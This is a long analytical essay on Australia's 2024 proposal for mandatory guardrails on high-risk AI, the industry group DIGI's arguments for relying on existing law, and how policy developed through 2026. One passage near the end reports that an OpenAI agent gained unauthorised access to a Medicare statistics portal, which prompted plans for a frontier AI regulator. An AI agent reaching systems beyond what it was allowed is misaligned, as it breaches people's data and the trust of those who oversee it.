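# DIGI's response to Australia's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI

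## September 2024: what the government proposed and who DIGI represents

In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten legal duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where it could cause serious harm. The department asked for comments on the guardrails, on how the law should define high-risk AI, and on whether Parliament should amend existing laws or pass a new one. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is an Australian industry association whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some members build general-purpose models, which the department proposed to cover regardless of how they are used.

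### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The government first consulted on safe and responsible AI in 2023, with a discussion paper open for comment from 1 June to 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. In January 2024 the government published *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (Australian Government, 2024). It concluded that existing laws probably do not prevent harms from AI before they occur, and reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act. (This summary covers industry groups as a class and does not show what DIGI argued.) In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*,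 the minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, left both options open and promised more consultation. The department then developed the guardrails with a temporary group of experts and published its proposals paper, which was open for comment from 5 September to 4 October 2024 (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024).

### What would count as high risk

The proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), has two categories of high-risk AI. The first covers systems whose uses an organisation knows or can foresee. The organisation would judge its own system, having regard to six principles:

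- (a) the risk to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, without justification, and under Australia's international obligations
- (b) the risk to a person's safety, or to their health in body or mind
- (c) the risk that a person's legal position suffers, that the system defames them, or that it affects them in some other way of similar significance
- (d) the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
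- (e) the risk to the broader economy, society, environment and rule of law
- (f) how severe and extensive the impacts under (a) to (e) would be.

None of the six principles sets a threshold. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on principle (f), under which an organisation could weigh how many people the system affects, who they are, how likely the harm is and how well any safeguards work. Two companies with similar products could apply it in good faith and reach different conclusions.

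The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. The department objected that a list can include harmless uses within a risky field, and said that principles adapt more easily as the technology changes. But it asked respondents whether they would prefer a list, which uses should go on it, and whether the government should ban any uses outright.

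The second category is general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, regardless of how they are used. It reasoned that nobody can foresee everything people will do with such a model, and that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

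It is unclear how firmly the department meant "all" GPAI models. Earlier in the same document, it described the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models, and it asked respondents whether the guardrails should apply to every GPAI model or only to those that met some test. One possible test was computing power, with example thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS (a measure based on counting arithmetic operations). Another was the advice of a scientific panel. Because most highly capable models come from overseas, the department wanted Australia's rules to fit with foreign ones, which differed from each other. Canada's draft law put duties on all GPAI models, while the EU put basic duties on all of them and further duties on those posing "systemic risk".

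### The ten guardrails

Guardrails 1 and 2 would require an organisation to publish an accountability process, with named roles and a plan for complying with the law, and to maintain a process for finding and reducing risks. Guardrails 3 and 4 would require it to secure its AI system, check the quality and origin of the system's data, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.

Guardrails 5 to 7 protect people affected by AI systems. Humans must be able to oversee the system and step in. Organisations must tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI has generated content. Only "best efforts" were required for disclosing AI-generated content, because labelling techniques were still immature. People harmed by a system must be able to challenge the result.

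The last three guardrails would require companies along the supply chain to share what they know about data, models and risks (8), keep records that outsiders can check (9), and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the guardrails, before the system goes on the market (10). The department had not settled whether the developer, a third party or a regulator would carry out that assessment.

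Developers of GPAI models would also have to attack their own models in testing to look for dangerous capabilities, and take responsibility for risks in every client use they could foresee. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

### A worked example: screening job applicants

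Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and decides which applicants are suitable for a job. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources classed a very similar example as high-risk because it could affect a person's access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Principle (a) applies because of discrimination law, and principle (d) because of the effect on groups. The department cited a hiring program that Amazon scrapped after it favoured men. Principle (c) also applies, since losing a job opportunity is a significant effect even where no legal right changes. The tool has little effect on health and safety. Under principle (f), a tool that rejects thousands of applicants for large employers is a more serious concern than one that a single small firm tries out.

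The department thought a system that fills in payroll forms from attendance data was unlikely to be high-risk, but a rostering system might be, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A tool that only extracts dates and qualifications from CVs for a human recruiter is harder to classify. The EU exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and the department said a similar mechanism might suit Australia.

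The developer, the company that built the tool, would have to do most of the technical work. It would check the training data for bias, test how the tool performs for different groups of applicants, design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule its output, and keep the technical records. It would also give the employer a description of the tool's data sources, limits and risks, and complete the conformity assessment before the first sale.

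The employer, as the deployer, would put someone in charge of the tool, train the staff who oversee it, follow the developer's instructions and watch for problems in its own hiring. It would also tell applicants that AI was involved, give them a way to complain, and report serious failures to the developer.

Many such tools would be built on someone else's GPAI model, so three parties would be involved. The model's maker would have the GPAI duties. The software company would also count as a developer, because the department's definition includes anyone who adapts or combines models. An employer that retrained the tool on data about its own past hires might also change from a deployer to a developer. The department asked for views on how much adaptation should make a deployer a developer.

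### Three ways to legislate

The department did not carry the CV example into its legislative options, but the mechanics follow from its descriptions of them.

Under option 1, the domain-specific approach, each government agency would review its own laws and write the guardrails into them. For the hiring tool, that means amending employment, anti-discrimination or privacy law. The employer would be easier to regulate than the developer, because many existing laws apply to those who use a technology in business but not to those who make it. The department also conceded that option 1 could introduce checks before sale only where existing law already allows for them, as it does for medical products. Hiring has no obvious equivalent, so there would probably be no law under which to require the developer's conformity assessment.

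Option 2, the framework approach, would put the definitions and guardrails into one new act, but they would have no effect until another law referred to them. Once employment law referred to them, the employer would use the same definition of high risk as a bank or a hospital, and the existing regulator would enforce the duties with its existing penalties. The developer could still avoid the duties if employment law did not apply to it.

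Option 3 is a standalone AI act for the whole economy. It would bind developers and employers directly, without requiring changes to employment law. A new or existing regulator would enforce it. Where another law already met or exceeded the act's standard, that law could take precedence. Canada's draft act excluded medical devices on similar grounds.

| Option | Advantages the department listed | Drawbacks the department listed |
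|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific approach | Familiar laws and little disruption; less duplication for firms in a single sector; room to learn step by step; rules that fit their context | Wider gaps and clashing definitions; some regulators may lack the priority, money or skills; slow; heavier burden on firms that work across sectors |
| 2. Framework approach | Familiar regulators; one set of definitions; fewer loopholes; easier fit with foreign rules | Gaps in enforcement remain; limited reach to developers; many agencies must coordinate their reforms |
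| 3. Standalone AI act | Consistent duties and enforcement; full coverage, including developers; one reform in place of many; a regulator with AI expertise | Possible overlap with existing laws; harder coordination between regulators; time and money to find or create a regulator |

The department did not state a preference, but its analysis was most favourable to option 3. It wrote that good legislative design could mitigate the first two drawbacks of a standalone act. It was less optimistic about option 1, writing that even with strong central coordination, the government might need parts of option 2 or 3 to introduce checks before sale across the economy.

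### Who DIGI represents

In a July 2024 letter to the review of the Online Safety Act, Australia's main law on harmful online content, DIGI (2024) listed 13 members: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch, X (formerly Twitter) and Yahoo. Microsoft had been added since DIGI (2023) gave the Treasury a list of members in February 2023.

The guardrails would affect these companies differently. By mid-2024 Google (with Gemini), Meta (Llama) and Microsoft (Phi) had all released their own general-purpose models, and Apple had announced some that June. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, also builds them. X offered its users Grok, a model from xAI, which was then a separate company also owned by Elon Musk. The model builders had the most at stake, since the guardrails would apply to their GPAI models whatever customers did with them, and the extra duties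 on testing and training runs would fall on the same few firms. Members such as eBay and Spotify would more likely be covered as deployers, and only where their own uses of AI were high-risk.

On its home page, as of March 2026, DIGI committed to working on issues of interest to all its founding members and "never on the singular interests of individual members". The 2024 letter described all 13 members as founding members. If DIGI keeps to this commitment, its public positions should be acceptable to members as different as Google and eBay, which makes them a poor guide to what either company would have asked for alone.

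DIGI also writes and runs industry codes of conduct, some of them voluntary. After the government asked the major platforms for a code on disinformation, DIGI wrote one. It now administers that code, under which companies publish transparency reports, and appoints an independent reviewer (DIGI, 2025). In July 2024, seven DIGI members, including Google, Meta and TikTok, launched a code against online scams that DIGI had developed, according to Mi3's *Tech titans unite to combat online scams with Australian Code* (2024).

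The codes under the Online Safety Act are binding. DIGI and Communications Alliance, another industry body, jointly led the drafting, which took 21 months and involved more than 285 industry participants. Six codes were in force by July 2024, including those for search engines and social media services. The government's proposals paper uses the search engine code as a case study of existing law applied to AI. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asked for changes so that the code would cover generative AI, and registered it in September 2023. Since March 2024, search companies have had to take steps to keep AI-generated child sexual abuse material out of their results and to make clear when a user is dealing with an AI feature. So before the department asked for comments, DIGI had already helped write binding rules on AI under an existing law, which is close to what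 option 1 would involve in other fields.

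## October 2024: DIGI's arguments on high risk, a standalone act and existing law

Searches found neither a DIGI submission on the guardrails nor the text of DIGI's 20 June 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. DIGI may well still have responded to the guardrails consultation. In *Published responses*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had received over 300 submissions, that most submitters had agreed to publication, and that technical problems might have left some submissions off its site.

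DIGI gave its view on AI legislation to a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI. Its evidence is number 155 in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*. The *Dissenting report* by two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, cited DIGI's view that many "uses of AI systems" in Australia were "already subject to regulatory frameworks". DIGI argued that the government should consider clarifying and strengthening those frameworks before passing any AI-specific laws.

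DIGI wanted existing frameworks clarified and strengthened first, but the summary by Senators McGrath and Reynolds doesn't suggest that it ruled out an AI act for good. DIGI's request to strengthen the frameworks, as well as clarify them, also allowed that some might be inadequate, although the senators give no example from DIGI of a specific law or gap.

It is harder to say which of the department's three options DIGI would have chosen. A regulator can clarify a law just by publishing guidance. Strengthening a law could mean amending it, as option 1 proposed, but option 1 would also add ten AI-specific duties to existing laws, and DIGI might have counted those as AI-specific laws too. Options 2 and 3 both start with a new act, so DIGI would presumably have wanted to postpone either one. The committee was already holding hearings in May 2024, and DIGI probably wrote its evidence before the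 department published these options.

The senators cited DIGI, the Financial Services Council and the Governance Institute of Australia to support their own conclusions, so they had a reason to pick the passage that suited them. Google, Meta and Microsoft made separate submissions to the inquiry and answered senators' questions after a hearing on 16 August. Their views may have differed from DIGI's or been more detailed.

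### How much existing law covers

DIGI's factual claim, though limited, is easy to support. The Governance Institute named the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law as laws that the government could adapt to AI. The Australian Treasury (2025) describes the consumer law as economy-wide, principles-based and "technology-agnostic". A business that misleads its customers breaks that law whether an employee or a chatbot gave the misleading answer.

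Regulators were also already working out how their laws apply to AI. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) brings together the regulators for competition and consumer protection, the media, privacy and online safety. It published working papers on algorithms and large language models in 2023. DP-REG (2024) told the department that in September 2024 it had added a paper on models that generate several types of content, including their use in scams and misinformation.

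But a law can cover a use of AI and still do little to prevent the harm or help the person harmed. The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), called the proposals paper thoughtfully prepared and described its premise as the possibility that current law may not adequately remedy some harms from AI. The academics Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) went further, writing in their submission that Australia's laws and its systems for enforcing them were not fit for purpose, and that the government agreed.

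Both sides can be right about the tool that screens job applicants. Discrimination law already regulates this use of AI, in DIGI's sense, because it bars an employer from rejecting people for their sex or race and from using a neutral-looking test that unreasonably disadvantages one group. But an applicant who receives only a rejection email may never learn that software made the decision, and cannot compare how the tool treats different groups. Consumer law is unlikely to help much because the employer, not the applicant, buys the tool. Privacy law governs the personal information in the CV, but in 2024 it exempted most small businesses.

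Parliament could fix part of this as DIGI suggested, by amending employment or discrimination law to make employers tell applicants about the tool and let them challenge the result. Few existing laws would apply to the tool's developer before the sale, so DIGI's argument is much stronger for deployers than for developers.

Another question is how long to keep reviewing existing laws. The government's January 2024 conclusion about their limits concerned the law in general, but a gap analysis that properly tested DIGI's claim would have to examine the laws one at a time. The Treasury's report on AI and consumer law does this for one law. It covers, among other things, how to establish liability when supply chains are complex and what defences are available in actions over defective goods. It appeared in October 2025, a year after the guardrails consultation closed.

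A gap analysis also can't find every gap. The Law Council told the inquiry that, besides the foreseeable harms, there are risks that may only come to light later, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's report. This is a good reason not to make new law wait for a complete review, but a weaker reason to choose any particular new law, since Parliament would be guessing at the same unknown harms when it wrote an AI act.

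### For and against a standalone act

The best answer to DIGI's argument came from the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet users. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) supported option 3 as a "default baseline" for government and the private sector, with domain-specific rules added where needed. A baseline makes the order of reform less important, because existing laws that already deal with a harm well can continue to do so, and the act applies to other harms until someone has checked whether existing law covers them.

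Other supporters of new legislation also saw no need for the government to choose between an AI act and better general laws. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, understood the guardrails as a complement to reforms under way on copyright, automated decision-making and digital platforms, but took no position on whether the government had the overall mix of reforms right. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the consumer group CHOICE asked for an AI act, an AI commissioner, and reform of privacy and consumer law.

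Support for option 3 extended beyond consumer groups. The Australian Academy of Science, in *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), recommended a new act for the whole economy and a national plan to build Australia's own AI capabilities. The MEAA, the union for journalists and artists, called an economy-wide act the only option that would deliver safe and responsible AI, as Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly*. The union wanted the act to work alongside workplace, copyright and privacy law.

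By contrast, the Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, told the department that it did not support an overarching AI act or a single AI regulator. In the passages Swan quoted, the council mostly objected to the regulator, saying that setting one up would be "time-consuming and costly", would concentrate expertise in one place and would give other agencies less reason to build their own.

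These are serious objections to the AI commissioner that CHOICE wanted. They are weaker against option 3 itself, because the department had said that an existing regulator could enforce the act. The independent, well-resourced regulator that ACCAN asked for could also be an existing one. The council's worry about expertise is reasonable. If a bank's lending model discriminates, people who understand lending and people who understand models need to work together, and a separate AI agency could make that less likely. But leaving AI to existing regulators also takes time and money. Each would need its own specialists, and DIGI and Communications Alliance had needed 21 months to draft codes under the Online Safety Act alone.

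*Google warns of regulatory burden, rejects standalone AI law in Australia* (Sinha, 2025) reports that Google, a DIGI member, opposed a standalone act in its own submission. Google warned of a heavier regulatory burden in an "already-stretched economy" and criticised the act as one-size-fits-all. Part of that criticism would apply to any of the options, since the department proposed the same ten guardrails under all three. The options do differ in who interprets the guardrails. Under option 1, health and financial regulators could each adapt a testing duty to their own field, whereas under option 3 a single regulator might apply it identically to both. For a company like Google, which sells to every sector, it is unclear which would be the lighter burden. The department itself had listed heavier costs for firms that work across sectors as a drawback of option 1.

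Google's submission points in a similar direction to DIGI's position but is not evidence of it. Opposing a standalone act is a firmer position than asking the government to look at existing law first. DIGI's membership had become somewhat more mixed by 20 December 2024, when the list it gave the Treasury included HelloFresh and Pinterest but no longer Linktree (DIGI, 2024). A meal-kit company and a developer of large language models could easily agree to start with existing law, but they might have found it harder to agree on anything more specific.

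Some of the regulators had doubts about a standalone act too, and these are harder to dismiss as commercial self-interest. DP-REG warned that a law specific to AI could fall behind the technology, and that its enforcement could duplicate what existing regulators do. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, preferred option 2 to a new regulator for AI. (The OAIC is a member of DP-REG, so these are not two independent opinions, and both bodies would lose some of their role to a new agency.)

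The warning about outdated law is strong if an act describes particular techniques or sets fixed limits on computing power, but much weaker if the act imposes broad duties to test, monitor and keep records. The warning also applies to the alternatives. If Parliament wrote the guardrails into a dozen existing laws under option 1, it would have to update the wording in each of them.

The argument about duplication is stronger. If the hiring tool discriminated, then under option 3 the AI regulator could investigate the employer for poor testing and oversight while the Australian Human Rights Commission handled a discrimination complaint. The department suggested that the stricter law would take precedence, but someone would have to decide which law that was. Discrimination law is stricter than the guardrails in that it prohibits the outcome, but looser in that it does not require a developer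 to test the tool before sale. An act could deal with this by assigning each duty to one regulator, but that would take more careful drafting than a general rule of precedence.

### Principles, lists and whitelists

Any of the three options would need a definition of high risk. McGrath and Reynolds report nothing from DIGI on the subject, and its members' interests differ too much to safely infer a position. Those who did comment were divided differently on the definition than on a standalone act. CHOICE wanted an AI act with a principles-based test. The OAIC, which did not want an AI-specific regulator, also supported the department's definition. Per Capita, a think tank, agreed with CHOICE on an act and a commissioner in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), but it wanted the government to list high-risk settings.

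The Human Technology Institute proposed changes to the department's principles but kept the principles-based approach. Its proposal is probably the best case against a fixed list in the consultation, because the institute treats the flaws in the principles as fixable through better drafting. The most important flaw is the lack of a threshold, since a company that assesses its own hiring tool has an incentive to decide that the tool's effects are not severe enough to count.

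With a list, that company would have no such choice. If the list included recruitment, the tool would be high-risk, and the employer and the applicant could find this out by reading the list. But as the department had objected, the list could also cover harmless products, such as a program that only copies dates and qualifications out of CVs. A list could also be too narrow. If it named recruitment but not rostering, it would exclude the system that ignores an employee's caring duties, even if that system did more damage to people's working lives.

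The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), another technology industry body, took the opposite approach and asked for a whitelist of beneficial uses. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) also supported clear, risk-based rules that were flexible enough for innovation. A whitelist would give firms the certainty of a list without extending the guardrails to new uses. But a beneficial use can still cause harm. A hiring tool that saves recruiters weeks of reading can still reject women at a higher rate than men. A whitelist of uses with little potential for harm would make more sense, and the program that copies out dates would be a good candidate for it.

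These approaches are compatible. Parliament could put the principles in the law and have a regulator publish examples of uses that are high-risk, such as recruitment decisions, and uses that are not, such as simple data extraction. Companies would then have to judge for themselves only the uses that the regulator had not yet considered. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the hiring tool, and the law could still cover new products that no list had anticipated. It would also give the regulator a lot of power, and firms would want a way to contest its examples.

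### General-purpose models

These arguments don't settle how to treat general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the department proposed to cover whatever their use. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, made no specific recommendations but raised concerns about the department's definition of these models. It quoted the department's description of GPAI models as "AI systems that could be used for a wide range of purposes". That wording doesn't distinguish a model from a system built on it, although the guardrails treat the two differently. It also defines GPAI models by their range of uses, so a small model that anyone can adapt for many tasks would qualify as readily as the most capable ones.

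DIGI's argument about existing law does not easily apply to these models. DIGI spoke of "uses of AI systems", and existing frameworks mostly govern uses, such as an employer screening applicants or a bank assessing a loan. Employment and lending law do not cover a language model that its developer has trained but nobody has yet put to use. Someone could accept that many uses of AI are already regulated and still think that model developers should have to test for dangerous capabilities.

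One reasonable reply is that the law should concentrate on the point where harm occurs. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot know which employers will use it to read CVs, or what their applicants will be like, but the company that builds the hiring tool can test for that. On this view, that company and the employer should have the duties, and could get the information they need about the model by contract. This works if the model's maker is willing to share the information. A small software company has little power to make Google or Microsoft disclose details of training data, and guardrail 8 would have made sharing a legal duty. The reply is weaker still for harms that do not depend on any particular customer. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, its maker is best placed to discover this before release, and a review of employment, privacy and consumer law would not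 create a duty to check for it.

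## October 2024 to December 2026: how the consultation turned out

The government never legislated the mandatory guardrails. Most submissions had called for regulation and a Senate committee had asked for an AI act, but in December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws. In November 2026 it announced plans for binding duties and a regulator, but only for companies that develop the most advanced models.

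### The submissions and the Senate committee

On 16 October 2024, twelve days after comments closed, Swan reported in *The Age* that the minister, Ed Husic, had received 300 submissions and was about to publish 256 of them. Husic described overwhelming support for acting on high-risk AI, but a split over how to do it. Human rights organisations, media companies, umbrella groups and many academic institutions wanted a standalone act like the EU's. Australia's four biggest banks and technology companies such as Atlassian did not want one. Swan doesn't say how many submissions took each side. Those numbers would be hard to interpret, since a bank's submission would count the same as a single citizen's.

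The Senate committee that had taken DIGI's evidence published its final report in November 2024. It recommended an economy-wide act, similar to option 3, that would define high-risk AI by principles. The act would also include a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses, which would cover general-purpose models such as large language models. The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, which would probably have confirmed that the hiring tool was high-risk.

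Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, so this advice came partly from the government's own party. The government did not respond for more than 16 months.

### The Productivity Commission's interim advice

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister for industry and science. By then the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Productivity Commission for reforms to raise productivity, including through data and digital technology.

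In August 2025 the Productivity Commission's interim report advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until agencies had reviewed existing laws for gaps. According to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, the commission wanted the guardrails only where existing frameworks could not mitigate a harm and a new technology-neutral law was not possible. In *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the law firm Allens called the recommendations a significant shift in policy.

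Chalmers held an economic reform roundtable later that month, after which the government promised a gap analysis. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), published in The Policymaker a week earlier, had warned that delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm because AI was spreading quickly into critical fields. This is an objection to the pause, not to the gap analysis, since the department could have drafted a law while other agencies did their reviews.

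The government was also getting used to AI in its own offices. According to Middleton (2026) in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, the head of the prime minister's department told the roundtable that the government had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work but couldn't.

### What the National AI Plan put in place of the guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has no mandatory guardrails. Established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each agency and regulator is responsible for AI harms in its own field. The department added that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

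The guardrails remained voluntary. The government had published a voluntary version in 2024, whose tenth item asked organisations to consult the people affected, in place of the conformity assessment in the mandatory proposal. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, published guidance that condensed the ten items into six "essential practices". Under this guidance, a company that sells a hiring tool should test it, and an employer that uses the tool should be open about doing so. Neither breaks a law by ignoring the advice, though discrimination law still applies to the employer as it did before.

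The plan's new institution, an AI Safety Institute, would test advanced models, share its findings with regulators and foreign counterparts, and collect reports from regulators about gaps in their laws. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, compared this with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute, A$50 million over five years for Canada's, and about A$460 million for Britain's in the 2025 spending review.

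Partis (2025) reported in *Businesses welcome National AI Plan* that business groups mostly welcomed the plan. In the Australian Industry Group's *The pragmatic and impactful National AI Plan should help drive productivity*, Innes Willox, who heads the national employers' association, called the plan "pragmatic" and was pleased that the government shared the association's view of existing law.

Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help hold technology companies accountable and make sure they complied with Australian law, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. This was optimistic, because the institute can advise a regulator that a company is breaking the law but cannot penalise the company itself.

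Digital Rights Watch, a digital rights group, made the sharpest criticism. Its *Media Release* (2025) said that the plan "folds to Big Tech" and that its better parts, such as privacy reform and stronger regulators, were aspirations without firm commitments. The group wanted separate AI legislation, and its main complaint was that the government did not want to regulate AI systems "before they harm people". The government itself had doubted in January 2024 that existing laws did this. The plan changes little, because developers can still sell an untested hiring tool even if an institute studies the risks and the law punishes discrimination.

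### The Productivity Commission's final report

The Productivity Commission completed its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), eight days after the plan came out. The commission welcomed the government's move away from the guardrails and asked the government to go further by committing explicitly to AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and did not want poorly designed rules to put that gain at risk.

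They had three objections to the guardrails. One was that the department had ignored the role that existing laws, or new technology-neutral ones, could play. This is not entirely fair, since options 1 and 3 both made room for existing laws. But the department had not checked each of those laws to see where the guardrails would add anything.

The commissioners also objected to treating general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as inherently high-risk, a rule that could cover everyday tools like ChatGPT and Claude. Their third objection was that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so do not directly prevent harm. Makers of medical devices already have similar duties, and a second set would cost them money without making patients safer.

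The objection about processes is the most important one for the hiring tool. The commission used almost the same case to explain technology neutrality, arguing that the law should target employers who discriminate against applicants, whether or not they do it with AI. But a rule about outcomes only works if somebody can detect the outcome, and a rejected applicant usually can't. ADM+S had told the commission that the opacity of AI systems and their supply chains makes existing laws "extremely difficult" to apply. Test results and records from the developer would give a regulator something to investigate.

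The commission replied that this is not true of every law, and that gap analyses should establish which laws it is true of. It also accepted that some products need their own rules, such as cars, which must meet Australian design standards before anyone can import them, a requirement close to a conformity assessment. So the commission and the department disagreed mainly about which AI products need checks before sale, and whether to finish the reviews before deciding.

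The reviews were far from complete. The commission knew of three that agencies had finished, on health care, medical devices and consumer law. The medical devices regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate", though it and the Treasury both found that the term "manufacturer" may need amending to fit AI. None of the three reviews covered employment or discrimination law. The Human Technology Institute had suggested avoiding the delay by doing a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The commission rejected this because the guardrails as proposed would still have been designed without the results. This objection is a good reason to revise the 2024 proposal, but a weaker reason to stop work on it.

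The commission also argued that the mere prospect of regulation can hold back investment. Its evidence from Australian companies is mixed. The AIIA reported a "wait-and-see" effect. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, when, and who would be liable. The government could have removed most of that uncertainty by either passing or dropping the guardrails. Montu, a health care company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

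The government also could not simply follow other countries. By the commission's count, jurisdictions with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those that had passed no AI law accounted for 49%. Canada, one of the department's models in 2024, had no AI law because its bill had lapsed before the 2025 election.

Those who gave evidence to the commission divided much as they had in 2024. Most supported gap analyses. Business groups, along with companies such as Amazon and National Australia Bank, generally wanted mandatory rules to wait until the analyses were complete, while unions, children's charities and digital rights groups generally did not. The commission counted the Governance Institute among those who disagreed with waiting, although McGrath and Reynolds had cited it alongside DIGI a year earlier in support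 of existing law. An organisation can think that the Corporations Act applies to AI and still want dedicated legislation.

### 2026: existing law, then a frontier regulator

The Australian Government (2026) responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, grouping the recommendations by theme without saying whether it accepted or rejected the one for an AI act. It repeated that established laws would remain the foundation and said that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator".

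It also listed changes to particular laws. Some were complete, such as a 2024 amendment confirming that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers AI-generated ones. Others were commitments, including a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use to make them. An employer that uses the hiring tool to reject applicants with little human involvement would probably have to disclose this. The rule partly closes the disclosure gap and is the sort of amendment to existing law that DIGI had asked the government to consider. But few applicants read privacy policies,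 and it does not require the employer to explain a particular rejection or the developer to test for bias.

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took charge of AI policy. According to Middleton, some in Albanese's party wanted to offer frontier AI companies legal exemptions, and others wanted "to put the whole thing in a box". In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. They expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. At this stage the detailed rules were about data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The ministers also promised that artists would keep control over whether companies train AI on their work.

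Later that month the government published its priorities for consumer safety. According to the Attorney-General's Department, they included the digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, and consumer law on practices such as using surveillance to set prices. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but pointed out that most of these were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. Such delays are a problem for the case for relying on existing law, which is much less reasonable if the government doesn't keep amending it.

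A security incident brought AI-specific duties back. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

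On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security standards for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

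*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, said it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. If it had not, the law had a gap that a review of consumer or employment law would probably not have found. The Productivity Commission's test for AI-specific regulation might then be met, at least for rules on reporting such incidents.

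The planned duties overlap with the guardrails on risk management, security and testing, and the planned independent evaluation resembles the conformity assessment in guardrail 10. But the duties apply to frontier AI, which the government defines as the most sophisticated models at the leading edge of the technology, a much narrower group than all general-purpose models. They do not cover deployers such as employers, or give people a way to challenge a decision. They would affect the hiring tool only indirectly, if its developer had built it on a frontier model.

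None of this is law yet. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* says the duties are to be part of the legislation for the Australian AI Standards. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had neither set a date for introducing a bill nor detailed the penalties.

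### Evidence of DIGI's part

The Productivity Commission's final report records DIGI's request that the government give regulators the resources to assess "to what extent AI is already regulated" under existing laws, in every sector where organisations will use AI. The commission included this among comments on its draft recommendations, so DIGI probably wrote it after the interim report. The request fits what DIGI had told the Senate in 2024, but is more practical, because a gap analysis needs people with the time and skill to do it. The commission names ten organisations that favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete, including the AIIA, the Tech Council and the Business Council of Australia. DIGI is not one of them, and the report does not show that it asked for a delay, though it may have held the same view.

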